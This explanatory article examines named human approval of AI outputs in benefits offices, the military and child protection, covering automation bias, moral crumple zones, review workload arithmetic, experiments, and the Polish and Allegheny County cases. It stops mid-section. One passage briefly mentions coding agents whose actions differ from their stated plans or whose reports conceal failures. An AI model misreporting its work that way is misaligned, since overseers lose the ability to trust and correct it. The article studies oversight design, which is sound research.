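# Requiring a named person to approve an AI system's outputs in defence and public services

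## What it means to require a named person's approval

An approval gate is a rule or software step that holds back an AI system's output until a person approves it. Public bodies and armed forces use these gates where a mistake could deprive someone of their income, liberty or life. Many rules require only that a human take part. Stricter ones require a named approver, meaning an identified person or office-holder whose approval the organisation must obtain and record before anyone relies on the output.

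Many official policies call for a human somewhere in the process. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance papers and other official documents. Twenty restrict decisions made by a machine alone, fourteen stress the discretion of the human who decides, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement, though Green found that none of the seven defines that word precisely. Canada's federal directive, for example, requires a human to make the final decision where the effect on people is likely to be high.

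Requiring a person's approval is usually called having a "human in the loop", but that phrase covers several different jobs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces it to aviation, where the human prevents accidents, to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises the consequential act, and to machine learning, where the human's corrections help to train the model. A rule that requires a named person's approval is closest to the weapons case, because someone must approve the action before it happens.

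### Where the gate stands

Suppose a benefits office uses an AI system to summarise claims and draft decisions, and one official must sign every draft. The office could place this approval step at any of three points in the process.

Approval could be required before an answer reaches its readers. For example, when a caseworker asks for a summary of a claimant's file, a named official checks that the summary is true and complete, and approves it before the caseworker sees it. Nobody has lost any money at this stage, but if the official approves a false summary, everyone who reads it afterwards will assume it was properly checked.

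Approval could be required before the output becomes a decision. Staff may already have read and argued about a draft refusal by then, and the official's signature gives it legal effect. An accurate draft may still be poor grounds for refusing someone, so the official also needs the rest of the file.

Approval could also come before an action, such as stopping a payment. Approval at this point matters most with AI agents, which carry out a chain of steps with little human direction. Many agents ask for permission as they work. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the person who gives it has to judge each step as an expert in the task, foresee side effects, and remember the agent's plan and what it has already done. They also report "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Mistakes at this point can be hard to reverse.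 If a payment is stopped by mistake, the claimant may lose a tenancy and not get it back when the mistake is corrected.

An approval requirement at one stage does not cover the others. If an office requires a signature on decisions but lets the AI system's summaries circulate freely, the official will often sign based on a summary that nobody approved.

The official in this example gives output approval, which means approving each individual answer, recommendation or action. With system approval, someone instead approves a whole system or type of use once, and individual outputs then need no signature. For instance, the head of the agency might approve automatic renewal of all small housing awards. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) treats system approval as authority that an executive exercises early, by approving objectives, thresholds and permissions,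 and keeps exercising over the policy and its exceptions.

Green wants governments to rely mainly on this earlier approval. He proposes that an agency be required to justify in writing its use of an algorithm, show evidence that any human checks work, and have that use publicly reviewed and approved before it begins. He argues that if policymakers trust an algorithm so little that they want staff to override it regularly, they should improve it or stop using it. However, nobody can foresee every case. Mitchell and colleagues make that point about agents, because no test before deployment can list all their possible sequences of actions, and conclude that people must also supervise while the system runs. The two positions are compatible, since an agency can approve a system and still require signatures on some of its outputs, but they differ on which check to trust.

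A person can supervise a running system without acting as a gate. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of language models, distinguishes a reviewer who must approve each output before it is released from a supervisor who watches aggregate behaviour and can intervene. If the benefits official does nothing, perhaps because of a week's illness, a gate keeps claimants waiting for decisions, whereas monitoring lets the decisions go out unchecked.

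### Control, authority and accountability

Authority is the formal right to decide. The benefits official has it in full, since no decision leaves the office without that signature.

Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* gives the standard account of accountability: an actor must explain and justify their conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For the official, the forum might be a tribunal, an auditor or a superior. Accountability therefore requires both a named official and someone entitled to question them.

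Control is the practical ability to change what happens. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and adds that it is relative to who holds it and at what level. The paper argues that control depends, among other things, on a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. The official's loop is weak at every point. The official sees a draft and a short summary, and has only as much time to decide as the day's queue allows. The official can intervene by sending back one draft, but tomorrow's drafts will come from the same settings. So the official may have real control over one claimant's case but almost none over how many claims the office refuses.

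Much of the remaining control is upstream control, which is power over what reaches the approver, exercised through data, thresholds, instructions to the model or the interface. It can be held by people who do not sign decisions. For example, an analyst might halve the gap between declared and recorded income that counts as suspicious, causing the system to draft many more refusals. A manager might set the quota at 1,000 drafts a day. A designer might make approval a single click but require a form with written reasons for each rejection.

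Qualifications can also be lost before a finding reaches the person who signs, without anyone intending it. Hill calls this "qualification attrition" and gives a business example in which a finding, held with moderate confidence, that option A is best if demand holds and a certain supplier stays available becomes a statement that analysis identifies option A as optimal. In the benefits office, "income above the limit if the March deposit was wages" could become "income above the limit", though each person may have summarised reasonably. Hill offers this as a theory for others to test, and it would apply to paper files too, but it explains why a diligent official can sign a bad decision. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) similarly argues that a person can remain responsible for the final decision while the system shapes their judgement by redistributing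 attention and confidence.

When the gap between authority and control grows wide enough, approval becomes nominal, meaning that it is given without the time, information or freedom needed to refuse. *LAAF* calls this "ceremonial" rather than substantive review, and warns that overloaded reviewers and fluent outputs make review more ceremonial. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls it "fictional human oversight" and proposes testing whether the institution can still slow, challenge and, if necessary, stop the system. An auditor could check this at the benefits office by having the official reject fifty drafts on a chosen day and seeing what happens to the drafts and to the official.

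An approver who has plenty of time and full authority to refuse can still show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers have measured this bias in many settings, and Green reports that neither training nor explicit instructions to verify outputs eliminate it.

### What the name adds and what it costs

The benefits office could meet a bare "human in the loop" rule by letting any member of staff click a button. Naming the official adds a record of who approved which draft and when, and gives a tribunal someone to question. An official who expects to explain a decision also has a reason to read it carefully first.

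An approval record that holds only a name and a time is less useful than it looks. Hill points out that a record can identify who signed without explaining the grounds that person accepted. A useful entry would also show what the official saw and what they had the power to do.

The same motive can produce defensive refusals. A wrong award carries the official's signature, but a correct award that the official declines to sign joins a backlog for which no one person is responsible. Refusing therefore carries little risk for the official, but it harms the claimant. Judges may behave similarly. Green cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges frequently override an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant, which raises detention rates. Fear of blame for a release that ends badly would explain this, though the evidence he cites does not establish the judges' motive.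 Greater care and greater defensiveness are both inferred from officials' incentives, and the balance between them probably depends on what happens to officials after each kind of mistake.

The other cost is that the organisation acquires a person to blame.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. This protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

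Her clearest case of authority without matching control is aviation. Computers do most of the flying in a modern airliner, yet American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the "final authority" on its operation. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew mishandled the stall that followed. The aircraft crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. American news reports concentrated on the crew, although Airbus had already recognised the icing problem and begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on that aircraft.

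Elish found the pattern again in 2018, after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's factory-fitted safety features, including automatic braking, were off whenever that software was driving. The local police chief nevertheless said early on that Uber would probably not be at fault, and he did not rule out charges against the safety driver.

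The same pattern occurs in public services. The Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigation. The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Green accepts that they could have investigated better, but he holds the chief and the suppliers more responsible, because they chose to put the technology into use and the chief had said it was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

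*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an AI agent that services loans and a reviewer who faces 300 of its proposals a day. The reviewer approves the freezing of customers' accounts. The organisation remains responsible for the frozen accounts despite that approval, and the reviewer's signatures are evidence that the organisation's oversight design failed. The problem needs to be fixed earlier, at the stage where the system based its plan partly on an attribute it had inferred.

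Elish states several limits to the concept of a moral crumple zone. Not every complex system has one. In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses, and the blame went to the manufacturer and its software rather than to the technicians. The technicians had no way to see the fault, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiry, when investigators had already assigned blame. Elish also uses the term to mean more than a scapegoat, since the technology keeps its reputation as faultless because the human appears to be the faulty part. She writes about how people perceive blame, mainly in the United States, rather than what courts decide.

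The definition also limits the term to people with little control. Suppose the approver in the benefits office were the head of the agency, who bought the system, set the quota and could suspend the operation with one email. This person would deserve the blame, and calling them a victim of the system would be an excuse. The Detroit chief was much closer to this position than the detective was. Seniority alone does not prove that an approver had control, since a senior officer may also lack the facts or the time. The test is whether the approver could really have refused, and whether they could have changed the conditions under which they were signing.

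### The arithmetic of one approver

Some simple sums show how much a signature can carry. All the figures are illustrative.

If the benefits system produces 1,000 drafts a day and 5 per cent are wrong, the official receives 50 wrong drafts a day. If the official catches 60 per cent of them, 30 are stopped and 20 are signed and sent out. In general, the number of signed errors is the number of outputs, times the error rate, times the share of errors that the approver misses. The approval step prevents 30 errors a day, but over a year of 250 working days the same official still signs 5,000 wrong decisions.

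At 30 seconds a draft, the review takes 8.3 hours without breaks, which is already longer than an eight-hour day. The table's higher catch rates for longer reading times are assumptions, and automation bias could make the real gains smaller.

| Time per draft | Share of errors caught | Wrong drafts signed per day | Hours of review per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 30% | 35 | 2.8 |
| 30 seconds | 60% | 20 | 8.3 |
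| 2 minutes | 80% | 10 | 33.3 |
| 5 minutes | 90% | 5 | 83.3 |

Reviewing each draft for two minutes would take more than four officials working full time, and five minutes would take more than ten, so the office could no longer rely on one named person for every decision. For comparison, the loan reviewer with 300 proposals has 96 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. A second person approving every draft would catch some errors that the first missed, but fewer if the two tend to miss the same ones.

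An official who fears blame may catch more errors but also delay correct decisions. Suppose the official holds back every doubtful draft, which raises the catch rate to 80 per cent and lets only 10 of the 50 errors through. If the official also holds back one in ten of the 950 correct drafts, 95 people wait longer than they needed to.

Improving the system before drafts reach the approver can prevent as many errors as having the approver read more carefully. If the agency cuts the share of wrong drafts from 5 per cent to 2.5, an official who still reads each one for 30 seconds and catches 60 per cent of the errors will sign 10 wrong drafts a day. That is the same number as if the official's reading time were quadrupled, but without extra staff.

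The agency could also combine output and system approval by sending only the 100 most doubtful drafts to the official and letting the other 900 go out unsigned. At five minutes each, the review again takes 8.3 hours. If those 100 drafts contain 40 of the day's 50 errors and the official catches 90 per cent of them, 14 errors go out. If the sorting is poor and the 100 drafts contain only 20 errors, 32 go out, even though the official's workload and catch rate are the same.

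## How well people catch an AI system's errors when they must approve its outputs

The calculations for the benefits office assumed that an official who reads each draft for 30 seconds catches 60 per cent of the errors. To find out how well real reviewers do, researchers need to measure both how many wrong outputs a reviewer stops and how many correct ones the reviewer rejects. The same person can approve wrong outputs because of automation bias and reject correct ones because of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is right.

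According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), which concerns decisions made with faulty algorithmic scores, the type of task and the level of automation indicate which tendency will dominate. A catch rate measured in one setting is therefore a poor guide to the rate in another. In most experiments, the participant also receives advice and then makes a choice, which differs slightly from signing or rejecting a finished draft.

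### Hiring and lending with a biased adviser

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran in the summer of 2023 with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a timed addition task and played a game in which they decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

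Of the professionals, 460 chose without help, 474 received recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 received recommendations from a "generic" model that used both. The generic model strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told both groups that used a model how it worked, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

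Despite the warning, the professionals followed the generic model as readily as the fair one. Those who chose without AI tended to favour women. That preference disappeared with the fair model and became a preference for men with the generic one. The generic model also led them to discriminate against Italians, while the fair model did not reduce bias over nationality.

The professionals often disagreed with the model. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by following the model every time, and the groups with AI earned no more than the group without it. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe this behaviour as algorithm aversion. Yet the model's small influence on each choice was enough to reverse the gender bias of the whole group. An auditor who checked only how often staff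 disagreed with the model would have concluded that they were judging independently.

The European Commission (2025) concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. The fair model reduced gender bias more than the warning did, and it did so before any recommendation reached a reviewer. However, removing gender and nationality lowered the models' accuracy from about 92 per cent to about 85 per cent.

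Reviewers may also accept advice mainly when it suits them. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) studied this "selective adherence", along with automation bias, in public sector decisions. Gaudeul and colleagues cite that work among studies in which people's reliance on AI depended on whether it supported what they already believed. In Gaudeul and colleagues' own data, professionals who said they preferred a certain kind of applicant chose more of them, but the effect was equally strong with the fair model, the generic model and no model, so the AI did not amplify their existing prejudices.

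### Identifying aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) used a military task to study 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft in a picture as their own side's or an enemy's. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing, and randomly gave correct or incorrect advice. In a control condition, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

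How often people changed their answers after AI advice depended on how much they knew about AI. The predicted rate was 20 per cent for those with the least AI background, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. Skill at the task also mattered. People who had identified every practice aircraft correctly changed their answer 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who had got none right. Changing an answer was not always a mistake, since some of the advice was correct.

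*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) measured the mistakes directly. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, took the same test as 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the picture against a guide, the cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in an estimated 8.3 per cent of cases (uncertainty range 4.4 to 12.1) and the public in 18.2 per cent (15.0 to 21.3). These estimates allow for differences in age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, and their ranges do not overlap. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one described as still in testing, whereas the public made almost no distinction.

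The cadets were no better than the public at accepting good advice. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent. Both figures may be too high. The researchers say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but their total for the public, 1,592, is close to the number of all easier rounds with AI advice (702 people, five rounds each, 45 per cent with AI, or about 1,580). If the count includes every round, participants who started with the right answer and got the same answer from the AI were counted as rejecting correct advice. The rates for following wrong advice would then be too low, because participants who had already made the AI's mistake would not be counted as following its advice.

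It is also unclear why the cadets did better. They are trained in military decisions and in working with AI, but Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove this training was the cause. The cadets took the test three years later than the public, after AI tools had become far more familiar. They were also better at the task from the start, and got 77 per cent of the practice aircraft right, compared with 52 per cent for the public.

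An official who must approve an AI system's outputs has a harder job than either group. Participants in the aircraft test committed to their own answer before they saw the AI's, but the benefits official sees the AI's draft first. Mitchell and colleagues report that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming a view. The simulated adviser was also wrong about half the time, and Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review in which people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. Officials may therefore find errors especially hard to catch when 95 per cent of the drafts they see are right.

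The aircraft test could only detect errors of commission, in which someone acts on bad advice. Automation bias also produces errors of omission, in which the system raises no alert and nobody acts. Requiring approval offers little protection against errors of omission, since there is no output to approve.

### Whether the person improves on the machine

The result of a single experiment can depend heavily on its task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

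People working with AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, was better alone (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The losses came in tasks where participants chose between set options (g = −0.27), which is what an approver does. In tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, the average effect was positive but not statistically distinguishable from zero.

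For approval gates, it matters whether the person or the AI performs better alone. In over 95 per cent of the systems studied, the person made the final decision after seeing what the AI proposed. The combination outperformed both when people alone were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues cite experiments by one research team that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. They suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI, while people who are worse at it than the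 AI overrule it in the wrong places.

Those experiments mostly predate today's language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) extends the same three researchers' work to generative AI. Drawing on 420 papers, it found that people with AI again outperformed people alone (g = 0.53) but again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons could be used for the second result, because few experiments had tested the AI alone. AI agents also did most of the searching, reading and extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The broad agreement with the earlier, conventional analysis is more persuasive than any individual figure.

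An agency may have good reason to keep its approver even when the software scores higher. A reviewer might lower average accuracy slightly and still stop the few errors that would have done the most harm, which a pooled average of accuracy, speed and quality scores would not show. The results do suggest giving the person a task other than re-judging a complete answer. In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. At the benefits office, the system might add up the deposits while the official decides whether the March deposit was wages. The analysis found an association across experiments, so dividing the work may not have caused the improvement.

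### Language-model answers and agents' requests

Participants in the aircraft test could compare the wings with a guide, but someone reviewing a language model's report often has no single correct answer to compare it with, and so relies on shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues, citing other researchers' findings, report that users have taken a fluent style or the presence of citations as signs that an answer is accurate. Experienced programmers supervising coding agents have trusted an agent's plan to show what it will do, and have assumed that code is correct if it passes its automated tests. Experts also rely on AI too much just outside their own field, such as when they use an agent to write code in an unfamiliar programming language.

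These shortcuts save time and often work. They fail when the agent's action differs from its plan, or when its report conceals a failure. Approval is required largely to catch these cases.

Coding agents that ask permission before they act leave a record of how often users agree. A very high approval rate can mean that users have stopped reading the requests, or that nearly all the requests were fine. Users choose the task, so most of what the agent proposes is something they want done. If an agent made 1,000 requests and 20 were harmful, for example, a user who refused only those 20 would still approve 98% of them.

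| How the user responds | Harmless requests approved | Harmful requests approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every request correctly | 980 of 980 | 0 of 20 | 98% |
| Refuses one in fifty without reading | 960 of 980 | 20 of 20 | 98% |
| Approves everything | 980 of 980 | 20 of 20 | 100% |
| Refuses anything doubtful | 900 of 980 | 2 of 20 | 90% |

A perfect reviewer can have the same approval rate as one who refuses requests at random. If a share p of requests is harmful, the approval rate is (1 − p) times the share of harmless requests approved, plus p times the share of harmful requests approved. When p is 2 per cent, catching every harmful request instead of none lowers the approval rate by only two percentage points.

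An organisation could test whether its staff are paying attention by planting some harmful requests and counting how many they approve. It could also check whether people spend longer on a request to delete files than on a request to read them, and whether they approve more as a session goes on.

### Explanations, training and accountability

Designers often add explanations of the system's outputs to help reviewers. In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither explanations nor displays of the system's confidence made a significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. People could make these gains without catching more errors, because an explanation that persuades them to follow a mostly accurate system will raise their scores. In the hiring and lending experiment, both models showed how each characteristic had affected an applicant's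 grade. The professionals could see that being a woman lowered an applicant's grade in the generic model, but they still followed it as readily as the fair one.

Kahn and colleagues cite a research review that favours designs that prompt people to check an output for themselves. A benefits office could do this by hiding the AI system's draft until the official has entered a provisional view of the case. This would put the official in the same position as the participants in the aircraft test, but each case would take longer.

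The West Point results give some reason to hope that training works, but a short awareness course could conceivably make some reviewers more trusting. In the nine-country survey, people with a moderate background in AI followed the AI more than people with almost none. The survey compared different people at one moment and did not follow anyone through a course, so it cannot settle the point. Naming automation bias is also easier than curing it. The European Union's AI Act mentions it explicitly, as Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) discuss in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, but the professionals with the generic model also had an explicit warning.

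*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites experimental research in which people showed less automation bias when they expected to justify themselves to others, which is known as social accountability. The paper considers this result important for decision-makers in the public eye, such as elected judges. It supports naming an approver only indirectly, because a name alone does not create accountability. The paper also reports that time pressure and complex tasks may increase overreliance, so a long queue may counteract any benefit of making a named official accountable.

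Whom the official answers to also matters. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the professionals in their study. These professionals saw themselves as representing their employer, and they put the company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. If a manager judges officials mainly by how many drafts they clear, naming an official as the approver may make that person more careful to clear enough drafts, rather than to catch errors.

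Approvers may lean towards refusing because of how observers assign blame. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research in which people judged harmful inaction less severely than harmful action, even when the outcome was the same. This gives some support to the worry that approvers will refuse defensively, since most people will see leaving a rightful award in the queue as inaction. The research does not establish how observers divide blame between the approver and the machine. Elish's accounts of the Air France and Uber crashes suggest that the person receives more than a fair share, but they are case histories without a comparison group, so they cannot show how people would have judged the same crashes without automation.

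### Green's case against relying on the reviewer

Green argues from evidence of this kind that people cannot reliably do the job that oversight policies give them, yet the policies make a flawed or controversial algorithm look safe to adopt because a human is supposed to catch its mistakes. The agency and its supplier can then use the tool and, if it harms someone, blame the person who should have stopped it. If he is right, an approval rule can do harm even when reviewers catch some errors, because the agency no longer has to defend the algorithm itself.

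Green's alternative, institutional oversight, requires a public review before adoption. An agency that wanted to rely on its reviewers would have to show that they catch errors, and experiments could provide that evidence. The hiring study suggests that showing reviewers often disagree with the model would not be enough, because staff there often disagreed with the generic model and the outcome was still biased against women.

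The best reply to Green is that agencies usually had people decide alone before they had an algorithm, and both meta-analyses support adding the AI to that arrangement while keeping the person. The bird experiment shows how much can be lost by removing a reviewer who knows the subject. Institutional review could also become a formality, because a panel that receives a long technical justification from an agency may lack the time or knowledge to challenge it, just as the official does with a draft.

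Green can accept most of this. He asks for evidence that a human check works, and an average gain across laboratory tasks is not evidence about one agency's tool. In the hiring and lending study, for example, the AI did not increase the professionals' earnings. It is still disputed whether a partial safeguard makes agencies less careful about which algorithms they adopt. Experiments on reviewers cannot answer that, because the researchers choose the system and the participants have no say in whether to use it.

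### Pressures a laboratory cannot reproduce

The stakes in these experiments were small. On average, the banking professionals earned 4.40 euros and the human resources professionals 6 euros, while the cadets received bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of their course marks. Wrong answers did not cause any applicant to lose a home, and participants did not have to explain their errors to a tribunal.

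The experiments were also short. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes, whereas a benefits official might approve drafts for years. Mitchell and colleagues connect AI agents to what Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation: the more a system does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are to step in when it fails. They propose rotating reviewers, preserving their skills through ordinary work and building deliberate pauses into the software. A 12-minute test cannot show whether skills fade or whether those measures would preserve them.

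Organisations shape behaviour too. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn note that the established practice at the time was to default towards the automated settings. The opposite mistake occurred in 1988, when the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. People taking part in a survey are not following a unit's habits or trying to persuade a crew.

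Laboratory results may also make reviewers look worse than they are. Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately gave their models the same information about applicants that the professionals saw. This made the comparison fair, but it left out what officials may know in a real office. An official may have spoken to the claimant, or may know that a local employer pays its staff late. The professionals believed that their value lay in this kind of judgement about an individual's situation.

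## Welfare and child protection officers in Poland and Pennsylvania

Job centres in Poland and a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave staff software that assessed people and allowed staff to reject its results. Polish counsellors changed roughly one result in 170, while screeners in Allegheny County rejected about a third of their software's strongest recommendations. Both groups were working officials whose choices affected real people, so they faced pressures that short experiments leave out.

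### How Polish job centres sorted the unemployed

In 2014 the Polish government introduced software that sorted unemployed people into three "profiles of assistance". The software used a 24-question form, which Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. It took eight answers, such as the person's age, sex, education and time out of work, from job-centre records. A counsellor filled in the other sixteen during an interview.

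Each answer carried between 0 and 8 points, and more points meant worse prospects. The software added the points into two totals, one for the person's "distance from the labour market" and one for their readiness to work. It multiplied the totals by fixed coefficients and compared the results with fixed boundaries to produce a profile.

People in profile I had the best prospects and could apply for a limited range of help, including money to start a business. Those in profile II could apply for the most help. Those in profile III lost access to almost all regular programmes and could use only a few optional or outsourced ones, which job centres rarely offered. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), from the German research institute HIIG, reports that 2 per cent of the unemployed were in profile I, 65 per cent in profile II and 33 per cent in profile III.

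The interview questions sounded open-ended, but counsellors had to choose from a fixed list of answers, which the ministry advised them not to show to the interviewee. The 22 possible answers to a question about what made it difficult to find work did not include homelessness or a criminal record. One counsellor told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that she ticked "too much competition" for a homeless person if she suspected that employers objected to the lack of an address. If someone would move abroad only for good pay, the counsellor had to choose whether to record them as willing or unwilling to move.

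*Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?"), by Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, showed that the ministry had done no statistical analysis to match profiles to people's needs. Officials instead adjusted the formula on pilot data until it divided people across the three profiles in planned proportions, at first 20, 60 and 20 per cent and later 15, 70 and 15. The formula did not estimate anyone's chance of finding a job, and a person's profile depended partly on how the ministry wanted to share out a small budget.

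### Why counsellors rarely changed a profile

Counsellors could change any profile the software proposed. They did so in 0.58 per cent of cases, according to a 2015 ministry letter cited by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska. The same researchers later put the rate below 4 per cent in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (2022). Many counsellors knew of the option, since 49.3 per cent had used it at least once.

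Changing a profile took more work than accepting it, because the counsellor had to type a justification. The software also displayed a warning that it recorded every change, and the ministry could see those records and ask about them. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article by the researcher Jędrzej Niklas, reports that staff mostly lacked time to consider results in detail and also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

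Counsellors had very little time for each person. In 2014 each counsellor was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people, and that December the average profiling interview lasted 5.2 minutes. In 2015, 69 per cent of interviews took four minutes or less, which left at most 15 seconds for each question the counsellor asked. A justification that took three minutes to write would have lengthened the average interview by more than half.

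The ministry's training manual also described the option narrowly, telling counsellors that they could change a profile if a person's attitude did not seem to match their answers. This advice treats the unemployed person as the likely source of error and gives counsellors little reason to look for faults in the scoring.

Counsellors had more influence than the 0.58 per cent suggests, because they could shape the result before the software produced it. They decided how to explain a question, whether to ask it at all and which answer to tick. HIIG reports that some adjusted the profile to match what the person wanted. The log of changed profiles could not record choices made during the interview, and the unemployed person could not see which answers the counsellor had ticked.

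*How Context Matters* (2025), a study of the Polish counsellors, argues that research on human oversight has focused on the limits of people's thinking and neglected their working conditions. It groups the influences on counsellors into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The Polish evidence supports this argument, because even a counsellor with no automation bias would have had good reasons to accept a doubtful profile and move on to the next person.

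### The Constitutional Tribunal and the end of the scheme

Unemployed people had no procedure for appealing against their profiles, and some did not know they had been profiled. The ministry kept the scoring rules secret until the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights organisation, won their release in court. According to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), the foundation's campaign persuaded Poland's ombudsman to take the scheme to the Constitutional Tribunal.

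The Polish Ombudsman (2016) objected that a government regulation, rather than an act of parliament, determined which personal data the job centres used. The Ombudsman also complained that the law gave people no adequate way to challenge their profile. In June 2018 the Polish Constitutional Tribunal (2018) upheld the objection about data. In a separate decision, it told parliament and the minister that they needed to close gaps in the law on setting profiles.

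The ruling on data did not depend on how carefully counsellors reviewed the results. When the government sent the repeal bill to the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, its explanation of the bill still stated that the counsellor took the final decision on each profile. That was formally true, and it matters under European rules on fully automated decisions, but it does not show how often counsellors exercised any judgement.

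The scheme ended in 2019. Flaszyńska (2020) attributes the decision mainly to the ruling, along with an evaluation in job centres. AlgorithmWatch reports that in the government's evaluation, 44 per cent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted it changed. Job centres had nevertheless been accepting nearly every result. The national audit office found profiling ineffective and potentially discriminatory, because single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in profile III.

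### How Allegheny County screens reports about children

In Allegheny County, a call screener decides whether a report about a child should lead to an investigation. The county must investigate reports of abuse, including physical and sexual abuse (Allegheny County Department of Human Services [DHS], 2024). It can choose whether to investigate other reports of possible harm, including many about neglect. Since August 2016, screeners have had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help with that choice.

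The first version used two statistical models. One estimated the probability that the child would be placed outside the home, and the other the probability of a further report. Both drew on the family's records with welfare, courts, behavioural health services and other agencies. The tool converted each probability into a score from 1 to 20 and showed the screener the highest score any child in the report received from either model.

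If any child's placement score was 18 or more, the tool labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in", its strongest recommendation. A screener could follow it without approval, but needed a supervisor's consent to decide against investigating. The approval rule in the benefits office worked the other way round.

### What screeners did when the scores were wrong

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that a technical fault had distorted some scores because database queries had wrongly returned zeros for parts of a family's history. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, examines how screeners responded to these scores. The fault offered a rare chance to study this, since researchers could not ethically have shown screeners false scores on purpose.

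The researchers used reports from January 2015 to December 2017, covering periods before and after the launch. They excluded reports without a score, reports that the county had to investigate by law, and reports about families already under investigation. This left 11,802 reports and 27,575 records, one for each child in a report. They recalculated the scores and checked whether screeners' decisions matched the corrected scores or the ones on their screens.

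The screeners' decisions matched the corrected scores better than the displayed ones. Screeners investigated 66 per cent of all reports labelled mandatory, but 57 per cent of those labelled that way by mistake. They were particularly good at noticing when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score was too low and around 30 per cent of the rest.

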